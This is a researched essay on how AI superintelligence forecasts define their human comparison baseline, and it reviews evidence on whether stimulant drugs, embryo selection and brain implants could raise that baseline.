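Another recent survey has been reported with two different definitions of high-level machine intelligence. Its 421 participants, mostly recruited online by AI Digest, forecast AI's progress during 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes this as AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* instead quotes Grace's wording about unaided machines and every task, which it takes to include robotics, so physical work such as roofing counts only under Epoch AI's description. Neither description specifies which year's humans the AI must surpass.

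| Definition | Humans to match or beat | Year of human standard | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| casens | Best in each domain | 2021, at least for the tasks | 28.1 months after weak AGI |
| Zhang and colleagues, main group | Median person paid for the task | None | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | "Human workers" | None | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 90th-percentile professional | 2025 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

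None of these definitions mentions genetic selection or brain implants. The table is a poor basis for estimating how much difference the comparator makes, because the respondents and survey years differ too. The 2026 panel had an easier standard than the 2023 researchers but gave a slightly later date, even after another two and a half years of rapid progress.

The 2019 survey allows a fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues gave the median-worker wording to a new sample. They gave the older wording, about doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, to 49 people who had answered it in 2016. The new sample's forecast was 2060 and the returning group's was 2076, so the harder standard got the later date, as expected. But the returning group was small, and its members had already given a somewhat later date than other respondents in 2016, so the gap may partly reflect who they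 were.

Other changes of wording have shifted forecasts in ways that are hard to justify. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, again by unaided machines that worked better and more cheaply than people. The forecast was 2116, against 2047 for all tasks, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Even within the question about tasks, respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at set years put it 34 years away. Researchers whose answers depend this much on phrasing have probably not worked out how an embryo-selected workforce would change their forecasts.

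Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If forecasters state which humans the AI must surpass, they can at least tell that they disagree about AI and not about the baseline.

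### A standard that moves by itself

A moving baseline can shift even if nobody invents an enhancement. For much of the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. *SRG 4* notes that it may now be ending. Proposed causes include better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead. One *SRG 4* reader roughly estimated that the fall in lead exposure alone might have added 5 points among American teenagers between the late 1970s and early 1990s. The same reader suggested that different causes mattered at different times.

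A gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to 15 points, or one standard deviation, in fifty years. If a forecaster had defined success as beating the average adult alive when the forecast was judged, the standard would have risen by that much without implants or genetic selection, even though test publishers kept resetting the average score to 100.

The Flynn effect's impact on the best people is less certain. If the whole bell curve moved up by 15 points, the share of people above the old score of 145 would grow from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 44. But reducing childhood malnutrition and lead poisoning may raise the average without making the leading physicists any better. People may also have become more used to the abstract puzzles on the tests, which wouldn't necessarily make them better at physics. So the Flynn effect is good evidence that an average-person baseline moves, but much weaker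 evidence about the best-person baseline that most superintelligence forecasts depend on.

The best human performance can also improve for other reasons. A mathematician in 2040 will know theorems that nobody had proved in 2021, and a programmer will have better programming languages. *SRG 4* lists writing, printing, trade and improved business organisation among the things that have made groups of people more capable. People who argue about enhanced humans seldom have these changes in mind, but a moving baseline includes them all.

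### The case for a dated baseline

A forecast keeps its meaning when its human baseline is fixed to a date. The fall in the Metaculus median from 42.2 to 28.1 months is informative because the target has stayed the same, even if some of the change comes from new forecasters joining. If the baseline moved, the same fall could mean that forecasters had become more optimistic about AI or less optimistic about brain implants. Forecasters who know computing well would also have to predict developments in medicine.

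A dated baseline also gives the judge a record to compare the AI against. Chess games, race times, examination results and published proofs from 2021 will still exist in 2040. The judge doesn't need to find the most capable enhanced person alive, who might be working secretly for a government or be unwilling to take part.

The record is less complete than it looks, however. For example, it doesn't show how well the best psychotherapist of 2021 would have treated a patient who arrived in 2040. Old examinations are also poor tests if the AI's training data included the answers. Sarma and colleagues say researchers have found this problem across widely used AI tests. The judge would need new problems of the same difficulty and living people to try them. People without later enhancements could stand in for those of 2021, but they would have had twenty more years of science to learn from. In a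 2002 bet, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor dealt with part of this problem by defining a human in terms that exclude certain enhancements.

A fixed standard also becomes less interesting as it ages. The Metaculus question can stay open until 2150, and by then its baseline will be as old as an 1892 baseline was when casens wrote the question. Few people today would care whether a machine could outperform the best physicist of 1892, who did not know about relativity or quantum mechanics.

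### The case for a moving baseline

Some users of a forecast want to know how AI will compare with the people alive at the time. An employer in 2040 will choose between AI and the workers available then. A government that wants human experts to check an AI's work needs to know whether any living experts can understand that work. If forecasters call an AI superintelligent because it surpasses the scientists of 2021, readers could wrongly conclude that human oversight is hopeless, even if enhanced scientists could still find the AI's mistakes.

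But a few such scientists would not tell most people much about their own prospects. If only Dana can keep up with the AI, everyone else still depends on her and on a machine that far exceeds them. Under a moving baseline based on the best human, superintelligence would not have arrived, but a dated baseline would describe most people's position more accurately. The argument for a moving baseline is much stronger when enhancement is widespread, but then a median or 90th-percentile standard would also reflect the change.

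People could also become less capable. If doctors and engineers rely on AI until they lose skills, a baseline that moves with human ability will fall, and an AI could meet it without improving. Nobody knows whether people will get better or worse. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would affect Americans over the next 20 years. It found that 72.7 percent of experts and 48.6 percent of the public expected AI to make people better at solving problems. For making difficult decisions, 58.3 percent of experts expected people to get better. Among the public, 36.9 percent expected them to get better and 39 percent expected them to get worse.

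## How much drugs raise human performance

According to *Beyond attention*, a paper on methylphenidate and honesty, 14 percent of people in the latest global survey said they had taken drugs such as methylphenidate in the past year to improve their thinking, up from 5 percent in 2015. Trials in healthy adults have found small gains on simple tests and little or no gain on harder tasks, so including these users in the comparator would probably not make it noticeably harder to beat.

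### Alertness and ability

Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up during the day and makes people sleepy. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), increase the activity of dopamine and norepinephrine, two signalling chemicals that affect motivation and wakefulness. Both drugs make brain cells reabsorb these chemicals more slowly, and amphetamine also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, acts on dopamine too, but *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have found its effects much harder to work out.

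All four drugs can make people more alert. An alert mathematician makes fewer slips and works for longer, but she may still be unable to follow a proof she couldn't follow before.

The drugs help most when people are tired. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, which pooled the results of earlier studies, found that caffeine improved complex thinking by about half a standard deviation in military personnel who had lost sleep. The comparison group was equally tired and took a placebo, so most of the gain may have been a return to normal. A question writer who wants to measure people at their best could let them sleep before the test.

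Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in children aged 8 to 11 (*Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*). They compared brain scans of 337 children who had taken a prescription stimulant that morning with scans of about 5,400 who had not. The children who had taken a stimulant differed from the others in a similar way to how children who slept longer differed from those who slept less. The brain's attention networks did not differ significantly between the stimulant group and the others. Children who slept too little got better school grades if they took stimulants. Among children who slept enough and did not have ADHD, those on stimulants reacted faster but did no better at school or on tests of thinking.

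Doctors and parents had decided which children took the drugs, so the comparison of grades was not an experiment. The evidence from brain scans is also mixed. A randomised trial, *Methylphenidate Promotes a Frontoparietal-Dominant Brain State Improving Cognitive Performance*, linked methylphenidate to greater dominance of brain networks involved in mental control, and that dominance to better performance.

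### Effects on laboratory tests

Researchers use different tests in drug trials, so they convert the results to a common scale called the standardised effect size. They subtract the average score on placebo from the average score on the drug, then divide by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. The participants, mostly in their twenties, took a single dose of a drug or a placebo and then did tests of memory, attention and mental control. The last column below converts each effect to IQ points by multiplying it by 15.

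| Drug | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | IQ points, if the gain were general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | 1.8 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine) | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | 3.2, but possibly none |

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would equal 3 IQ points only if general ability improved by that much, which these trials don't show. They found gains on particular tasks, and remembering more words from a list doesn't necessarily make someone better at physics. Methylphenidate improved recall by 0.43 standard deviations and sustained attention by 0.42, but had no clear effect on switching between tasks or keeping track of changing information. Of these four abilities, modafinil clearly improved only keeping track of changing information, by 0.28.

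The conversion also assumes that scores vary as much among the participants as in the general population. Many participants in such trials are students, whose abilities probably vary less. If their standard deviation were equivalent to 10 IQ points instead of 15, an effect of 0.2 would equal only 2 IQ points.

Roberts and colleagues think the true effects may be smaller than their averages, because they had to leave out 22 papers that did not report enough data, and many of those found no effect. They are less careful about dextroamphetamine, which they say produces no improvement and can probably be dropped from future research. Their estimate for it is the same as for methylphenidate, though much less certain, and their statistical test did not rule out a small benefit.

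An earlier meta-analysis, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva, Hook and Farah, 2015), combined 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine with 1,409 participants and also found small improvements. Neither analysis included caffeine. In a small trial, *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, caffeine improved men's sustained attention, methylphenidate improved their memory a day after learning, and modafinil had no significant effect on any test.

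### Chess, packing problems and exams

Chess is closer than most of these tests to the difficult intellectual work that a superintelligence forecast is about. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017) gave 39 male players each of the three drugs and a placebo on different days. The players then had 15 minutes per game against a computer program set to their own strength.

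Across all 3,059 games, the drugs did not significantly change the players' results. Players on the drugs thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time. When the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, players scored significantly better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo.

Reports differ on how large this improvement was. The chess journalist Dylan Loeb McClain (2017), in *Proven*, gives 15 percent for modafinil and 13 percent for methylphenidate. *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from ECNP, the society whose journal published the trial, describes a gain of about 0.05 points per game, where a win is worth one point, which is roughly the advantage of always playing white. Both reports can be right if players scored a little under 40 percent of the available points on placebo, since 0.05 would then be a relative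 gain of about 13 percent.

The adjusted result probably overstates the drugs' benefit. The drugs helped cause the losses on time, so excluding those games leaves out one of their drawbacks. Some players may also have run out of time in difficult positions that they would have lost anyway. Klaus Lieb, one of the researchers, said that the games had been too short and that other teams needed to repeat the trial.

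Even the adjusted gain is small compared with the gap between people and machines. For evenly matched players, an extra 0.05 points per game is worth about 35 points on the Elo scale of chess strength. *Doping im Schachsport* (Wessendorf, 2026) estimates the best chess programs at about 3,400 and lists Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, at 2,840. If Carlsen gained the full 35 points, the gap would shrink from about 560 points to 525.

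The chess researchers concluded that the drugs made players more able or willing to think for longer, but did not improve the quality of their thinking per unit of time. If so, the drugs should help people who have plenty of time. Bowman and colleagues tested something close to this with the knapsack problem, in which a person is given items with different weights and values and must choose the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. People can't reliably solve it by taking the best-value items first, because another combination within the limit may be worth more in total.

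Forty volunteers aged 18 to 35 took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one in each of four sessions at least a week apart. In each session they attempted eight problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. They ran out of time in only about 1 percent of attempts, so the time limit can't explain the results as it might in chess.

The volunteers found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But their loads were worth slightly less on average when they took the drugs. They also worked harder, especially on methylphenidate, when they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after taking a placebo. On all three drugs, each item they moved in or out added less value on average. Their first full loads also had less in common with the best solution, which suggests they searched less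 systematically.

A more recent trial, reported in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), had 75 students study four short texts and answer 60 questions about them the next day. One group took the drug before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos. The placebo group averaged 37.8 out of 72 points, the group that took the drug before studying averaged 39.4, and the group that took it before the exam averaged 40.9. None of the differences was statistically significant.

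The title is stronger than this evidence supports. The gap between the placebo group and the group that took the drug before the exam is about 0.36 standard deviations, larger than the average effect Roberts and colleagues found for methylphenidate. With about 25 students in each group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of around 0.8 or more. So the result is good evidence that methylphenidate doesn't greatly improve exam performance, but it is compatible with a gain of a few IQ points.

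None of these trials gave any drug for more than two days, but some forecasts concern work that takes months, such as writing software or making a scientific discovery. If a drug gave a researcher an extra productive hour every day, she might achieve more in a year without scoring any higher on a test. She might also sleep worse or become dependent on the drug. Experiments this short can't show whether the gains would outweigh the harms.

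### Whether the best people gain

Many forecasts compare AI with the best humans, so a drug's effect on top performers matters more than its average effect. Kay and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that people who start with low scores improve most on stimulants, while high scorers don't improve or even get worse. A common explanation is that people think best at intermediate levels of dopamine and norepinephrine. A drug can move someone with low levels closer to that optimum, but may push someone already there past it.

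Bowman and colleagues found an extreme version of this pattern. Volunteers whose moves were more productive than average on placebo tended to be less productive than average on each of the drugs, and the reverse was true of those who were below average on placebo. Luck on the placebo day could explain why strong performers fell back towards the average, but not why they fell below it. Still, forty people are a small sample for such a surprising result. Sambeth and colleagues found no sign that students' short-term memory affected how much methylphenidate helped them in the exam.

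None of these trials tested the kind of person who matters to a superintelligence forecast. Bowman and colleagues recruited their volunteers through campus advertisements. The chess players had a mean IQ of 127, according to Quartz, but their mean Elo rating of about 1,700 was more than 1,100 points below Carlsen's. The evidence suggests that the best people gain less than others, but researchers have extrapolated this from students and club players.

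Drugs could still raise the best human performance without helping the average expert. If experts took a drug only when it helped them, those who responded well would improve and the others would stay the same. But experts would need to know whether the drug helped them, and Kay and colleagues report that high performers on stimulants tend to think they have improved when they haven't.

If everyone gained 3 IQ points, which is a generous assumption, the share of people above the old score of 145 would almost double, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 390. This could matter a great deal to a country that wanted more scientists. But the highest scorer would also gain only 3 points, and an AI that far outperformed that person before the drug would almost certainly still do so afterward.

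### Screening people for drugs

A question writer could exclude drug users from the comparator, but a judge would struggle to enforce the rule. Caffeine is the most obvious problem, since banning it would exclude much of the world's scientific workforce. A ban would also cover prescription stimulants, which 6.1 percent of Americans use, according to Kay and colleagues. Many of these users have ADHD, and a physicist who takes methylphenidate for it may be treating a difficulty that other physicists don't have. Excluding her would remove a normal member of the profession, while testing her without her medication would understate her usual ability.

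People also hide their drug use. Wessendorf describes a survey of more than 7,000 chess players in which 3.5 percent admitted on an anonymous questionnaire to having used prescription or illegal drugs to play better. The researchers also used randomised response, in which chance determines whether a person answers truthfully or gives a set reply. Nobody can tell what an individual's answer means, but the researchers know the odds and can estimate the share who used drugs. Their estimate was 8.9 percent, which suggests that most users had not admitted it even on the anonymous questionnaire.

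Urine tests would catch some drug users. Wessendorf says the tests can detect amphetamines for one to three days. Chess has an anti-doping system, but testers took only nine samples across three tournaments at the 2022 German championships. Mathematics and diplomacy have no such system. The range of substances is also very wide, and *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* cites a study that identified 142 that people use to improve their thinking. If the question uses a baseline from a past date, testing is impossible, because a sample taken now can't show whether someone was on a drug when they wrote a proof in 2021.

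The measured effects are too small to justify this trouble in most superintelligence forecasts. If 14 percent of people gained 3 IQ points from drugs, the population average would rise by only about 0.4 points, which is less than one person's score varies from day to day. A ban could also make the ruling less reliable, because anyone about to lose a bet could claim that a human expert had secretly taken modafinil. The rules of the 2002 bet between Kapor and Kurzweil don't mention drugs, and on present evidence the omission is harmless.

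Drugs could matter more if the AI only has to equal the best humans, as in casens's Metaculus question, because a small gain could decide a close contest. A much stronger drug might also appear before a long-running question closes. To guard against this, the question's writer could allow only drugs already in use when the question opens. The judge would then have to investigate only if someone invented a drug far more effective than modafinil or methylphenidate, and such a drug would be hard to keep secret for long.

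## How much genetic selection could raise human ability, and how soon

Choosing among a couple's embryos by genetic score could raise the child's expected IQ by several points, which is more than drug trials have shown. But selection can't help anyone already alive, and a child born in 2027 won't turn 18 until 2045. Most proposals for much larger gains depend on making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which fertility clinics can't yet do.

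### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Embryo selection begins with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A doctor collects eggs, and a laboratory fertilises them and lets the embryos grow for a few days. Staff then remove a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. A company uses the DNA to calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents choose an embryo, and the doctor transfers it to the uterus. If the pregnancy fails, they try their next choice. Nobody changes any DNA, so the parents are only choosing among children they could have had anyway.

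A short formula gives the average benefit over choosing an embryo at random:

expected gain = accuracy × spread × expected maximum

Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the trait among siblings, where 0 means the score is useless and 1 means it is perfect. Spread is the standard deviation of the trait among one couple's embryos. The expected maximum depends only on the number of embryos. For ten embryos it is about 1.54, which is the average value of the largest of ten random numbers drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

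In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) used a spread of 7.5 IQ points. With a perfect score, the best of ten embryos would therefore gain 1 × 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points. The table below gives their results for a perfect score and adds a row for five embryos and a column for an accuracy of 0.5.

| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain with a perfect score | Gain at an accuracy of 0.5 |
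|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.2 |

Selecting from more embryos brings diminishing returns. Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, while doubling the accuracy of the genetic score always doubles it.

The spread of 7.5 points is cautious. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, gives a range of 7 to 11 points for siblings. The lower figure covers only the differences that common genetic variants could predict. Siblings' actual IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, because rarer variants, experience and luck also matter. The formula works with either spread if the accuracy matches it. But combining the larger spread with an accuracy of 1 gives a gain of 16 points, which is impossible because no genetic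 score could predict actual IQ perfectly.

### What companies and their critics estimate

Nucleus Genomics, an American company, began offering IQ predictions for embryos in mid-2025, and a competitor called Herasight followed about a month later. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the benefit of Herasight's predictor at 6 to 9 IQ points.

In September 2026, Nucleus published a figure of 14.3 points for ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the expected difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos. Parents who didn't use the service would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain is about 7.2 points. The formula gives nearly the same answer. Nucleus reported that its score explained about 19 percent of the variation in intelligence among family members. Accuracy is the square root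 of that share, about 0.44, and multiplying it by 10.6 and 1.54 gives 7.1 points.

Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Comparing siblings is the right test, because a score can predict well among strangers partly by reflecting their upbringing. Highly educated parents, for example, may pass on certain variants and also fill the house with books. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same house, so this part of the prediction can't help anyone choose among them. According to a summary of *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, about half of the predictive power of the scores in that study came from differences between families. The siblings Nucleus tested were all of European ancestry, and such scores usually predict less well for people of other ancestries.

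*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical analysis, simulated 100,000 families and found that choosing among ten embryos would add only about 6 IQ points, even with the best possible polygenic score. It assumed that common genetic variants explain at most 14 percent of the variation in IQ within families, a figure from a large study of siblings. The best score at the time explained 4.9 percent, which would give a gain of about 3.6 points.

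Nucleus's 19 percent may not conflict with this supposed maximum of 14 percent. Large genetic studies often use intelligence tests that take only a few minutes, and errors in the test results hide some of the genes' effect. If 60 percent of the variation in scores on a short test reflected lasting differences in ability, the maximum would rise to about 23 percent for ability itself. In any case, a company that advertises 14.3 points and a critic who considers the technology ineffective differ by only about one point on the average gain from ten embryos.

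They differ more on whether such a gain is worth having. According to the sceptical analysis, a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they retake the test after a month. In the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?*, researchers who evaluated the technology call the likely benefit vanishingly small, "perhaps a few IQ points", and the predictions extremely uncertain.

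The American Society for Reproductive Medicine also objected, concluding in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready to be offered to patients. In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, which reviews American advertisements for the industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

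This objection holds even if the average gain is real. With an accuracy of 0.44, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow up to have the higher IQ only about 64 percent of the time. Nobody has checked any of these estimates on adults whose parents selected them for intelligence, because no such adults exist yet.

### Losses in fertility treatment

An estimate for ten embryos assumes that the couple has ten healthy ones and that the best becomes a baby. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* drops both assumptions in its calculations. IVF patients typically have about five embryos. The best may not survive freezing, and the second best may fail to implant.

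Selecting among ten embryos with the best score available in 2016 would have added about 3 points. When Branwen included the losses recorded in two groups of real patients, the expected gain fell to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. The gain is proportional to the score's accuracy, so similar patients using Nucleus's score would gain only about 1 to 1.6 points. Fertile couples who used IVF only to select an embryo would probably do better, especially if they were young and could pay for several rounds of egg collection.

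Many parents will also give up some of the possible gain for other benefits. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses why most parents don't just choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. For example, a couple with a family history of schizophrenia might prefer the embryo with the lowest risk of it.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

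If laboratories could turn skin cells into eggs, a couple could have hundreds of embryos. Selecting with Nucleus's score would then add about 12 points with 100 embryos and about 14 with 500. Branwen describes steady progress on this technique, mostly in rats and mice but also with human cells, though it remains a hope for the industry. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Anomaly considers the technique a priority because the small number of embryos limits what even an accurate score can achieve.

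The same technique would let a laboratory select repeatedly without waiting for anyone to grow up. The laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these to make more embryos, and choose again, with only the last embryos becoming children. This is called iterated embryo selection, and EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing its current form in 2009.

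Shulman and Bostrom estimated that each round of selection might take six months or less. Their table gives upper limits of 65 IQ points for five rounds of choosing the best of ten and 130 for ten rounds, with diminishing returns in both cases. Ten rounds would take about five years, compared with more than two centuries for ten ordinary human generations. They expected embryo selection on its own to have a "significant (but likely not drastic)" impact over fifty years, but thought that eggs and sperm from stem cells could allow very large changes.

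Parents might not want the resulting embryos. Branwen guesses that producing the first ones would cost between $1 million and $100 million, so a laboratory would probably have to offer the same line of embryos to many families. The children might then be unrelated to the parents who raised them, and they would be unusually closely related to one another. To avoid the effects of inbreeding, the laboratory would need to start with many donors or use some of its selection to remove harmful variants.

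### Predictions far outside the human range

A gain of 130 points is almost nine standard deviations. To predict it, a researcher has to assume that each genetic variant adds the same small amount no matter how many others a person has. This assumption works reasonably well for people alive today, but none of them has anything like the combination of variants that ten rounds of selection would produce. Some variants that help people today might do nothing when combined with so many others, or might cause disease.

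The score would also become less accurate with each round of selection. Researchers usually know which variants tend to accompany high test results, but not which ones cause them. Often the cause is a nearby piece of DNA that parents usually pass on together with the variant. Each round reshuffles the DNA and separates some of these pairs, so the laboratory would increasingly select variants no longer linked to intelligence.

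Some results from families suggest that even the present scores are poorly understood. The sceptical analysis discusses a UK Biobank study that separated the effects of people's own variants on cognitive ability from the associations with variants their parents carried but did not pass on. The correlation between the two was about −0.59, although one would expect it to be positive. Taken literally, this would mean that variants that make people more intelligent also tend to make them worse at raising intelligent children. According to the analysis, an unknown bias in the data is a more likely explanation, which is a concern for any plan to use the scores ten times in a row.

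The best argument on the other side comes from farming, where breeders have pushed traits in maize and chickens far beyond the range of the original populations. Selection therefore does not always stop working at the edge of what already exists. But breeders raise each generation and can see which animals are lame or infertile. Iterated embryo selection is fast because it skips raising each generation, so a serious problem might go unnoticed until a child becomes sick.

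### Gene editing

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it isn't limited to the parents' variants. *Embryo Editing* adds that a clinic would need to edit only the embryo it was about to transfer, and that losing this embryo would matter less because another could receive the same edits. A more ambitious version, which Bostrom called "spell-checking", would remove the many slightly harmful mutations that everyone carries.

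In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. That work involved one gene, whereas intelligence depends on thousands. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 successful edits in the same embryo. Comparing the methods, Branwen writes that editing doesn't yet scale beyond a few changes, that each change risks damaging the cell, and that researchers generally don't know which variants to change. D'Agostino (2026) writes in *Optimized Offspring* that the effects of embryo editing on the human species are still unclear.

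### Could selected people raise the standard for AI?

Genetic selection could not raise the ability of adults before the 2040s. The first children selected with Nucleus's or Herasight's IQ predictions would turn 18 in about 2044, and most people need another decade to become leading experts. Forecasters on Metaculus expect superintelligent AI by about 2030, when these children will be starting school.

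Even after 2044, a small number of selected people would probably not affect the best human performance. Suppose 1 percent of a million children are selected and gain 5 points each. On a bell curve, the best of the 10,000 selected children would be expected to score about 163, and the best of the other 990,000 about 173. Exact scores that high mean little, but the most able person would probably still be unselected, because there would be so many more unselected children. If 10 percent were selected, the best in each group would score nearly the same. Branwen doubts that IVF use will ever exceed about 10 percent of the American population, because the procedure is so unpleasant. Wealthy couples whose children would have been unusually able anyway might use selection first, in which case the best selected children would overtake the best unselected children sooner.

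If iterated selection added even 50 IQ points without serious side effects, a few hundred people produced this way could raise the highest level of human performance in most intellectual fields. A question that stays open past 2060 and compares AI with the best living humans should therefore specify whether such people count, as the rules of the 2002 bet between Kapor and Kurzweil do for genetically engineered people.

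### Could a selected person be the superintelligence?

One round of embryo selection can't produce a candidate for superintelligence. If a couple whose children would average an IQ of 130 selected from 1,000 embryos using a perfect polygenic score, the chosen child would be expected to have an IQ of about 154. That is very high, but many people alive today score as well.

Iterated selection might in principle produce a superintelligent person, and the EA Forum describes it as a potential path to superintelligence. But that person would need enough time to learn, as well as an enormous gain in ability, in the range where predictions are least reliable. If laboratories could reliably make human eggs and sperm in 2035, ten rounds of selection would take until about 2040. A child born in 2041 would turn 18 in 2059 and might reach the front of her first field some years later. This schedule leaves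 no time for safety trials. Pearce, in *Biointelligence explosion*, is much more optimistic about how far biological intelligence can go, but expects the gains to accumulate over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years.

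## Brain implants and people working with AI

Unlike genetic selection, brain implants and AI tools could help today's adults, so both could affect a forecast that resolves within a few years. Implants have restored some speech and movement to paralysed people, but there is little evidence that they can take a healthy person beyond normal ability. AI already improves many people's work, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result is theirs.

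### Speech and cursor control

A speech implant records activity in the part of the brain that controls the mouth and voice. When the user tries to speak, a computer estimates the intended sounds, and a language model turns them into the most likely words. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The system got 97.5 percent of his words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, and he conversed at about 32 words per minute. A 2025 follow-up, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control*, reports that he later reached about 56 words per minute at home.

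Healthy people speak English at around 150 words per minute, so he had regained a little over a third of normal speed. Implants make many more mistakes when users only imagine speaking. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz et al., 2025) reports a system that got between 26 and 54 percent of words wrong with the same size of vocabulary.

Cursor control is closer to normal. Researchers measure it in bits per second by asking users to click on highlighted squares in a grid. A correct click is worth more bits on a grid with more squares (about 9.8 on a 30-by-30 grid), and each wrong click cancels a correct one. Neuralink, which makes brain implants, reported in its *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) that its first patient had reached 8 bits per second, or one correct click every 1.2 seconds on a 30-by-30 grid. The company's engineers scored about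 10 with an ordinary mouse.

An implant may soon let someone click faster than any mouse user. Erler and Müller would call this a narrow enhancement, since it would exceed normal ability without improving the person's memory or general intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, an interview with the enhancement researcher Anders Sandberg, also distinguishes upgrading people from the usual purpose of implants, which is to help people with serious disabilities or illnesses. Forecasters should therefore be careful about extrapolating from faster speech implants, because an implant that lets a paralysed physicist speak and contribute to physics again does not raise the standard an AI must meet.

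### Memory and attention

The most relevant evidence for enhancement comes from experiments on memory. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories. They then stimulated it with patterns based on those that had accompanied successful recall. Patients scored about 35 percent higher on memory tests with stimulation than without it.

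This was a small trial, and other kinds of stimulation have made memory worse. Jacobs and colleagues (2016) tested 49 patients and reported the result in their title, *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*. The patients in both trials had epilepsy, and their doctors had already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Epilepsy often damages memory, so a patient could improve by a third and still remember less than a healthy person. Neither trial tested reasoning.

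Surgeons have good reason not to open a healthy person's skull for research, so most studies of healthy people use devices worn outside the head. Erler and Müller describe a headband, tried in some Chinese schools, that monitors pupils' attention by recording electrical activity through the scalp. Its manufacturer says the data can help train pupils to concentrate, but other researchers doubt this. Erler and Müller point out that the headband might improve attention even if its readings were wrong, because pupils would know that someone was watching them. To test this, researchers would need to give some pupils a headband that looked the same but recorded nothing.

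### Bostrom's objections to implants

*SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's doubts about implants as a route to superintelligence. The first is about the risks of surgery. Electrodes can cause infections and bleeding, or move out of place. In his 2014 book, he cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on tests of attention, verbal fluency and verbal memory. Someone with a severe disability may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit.

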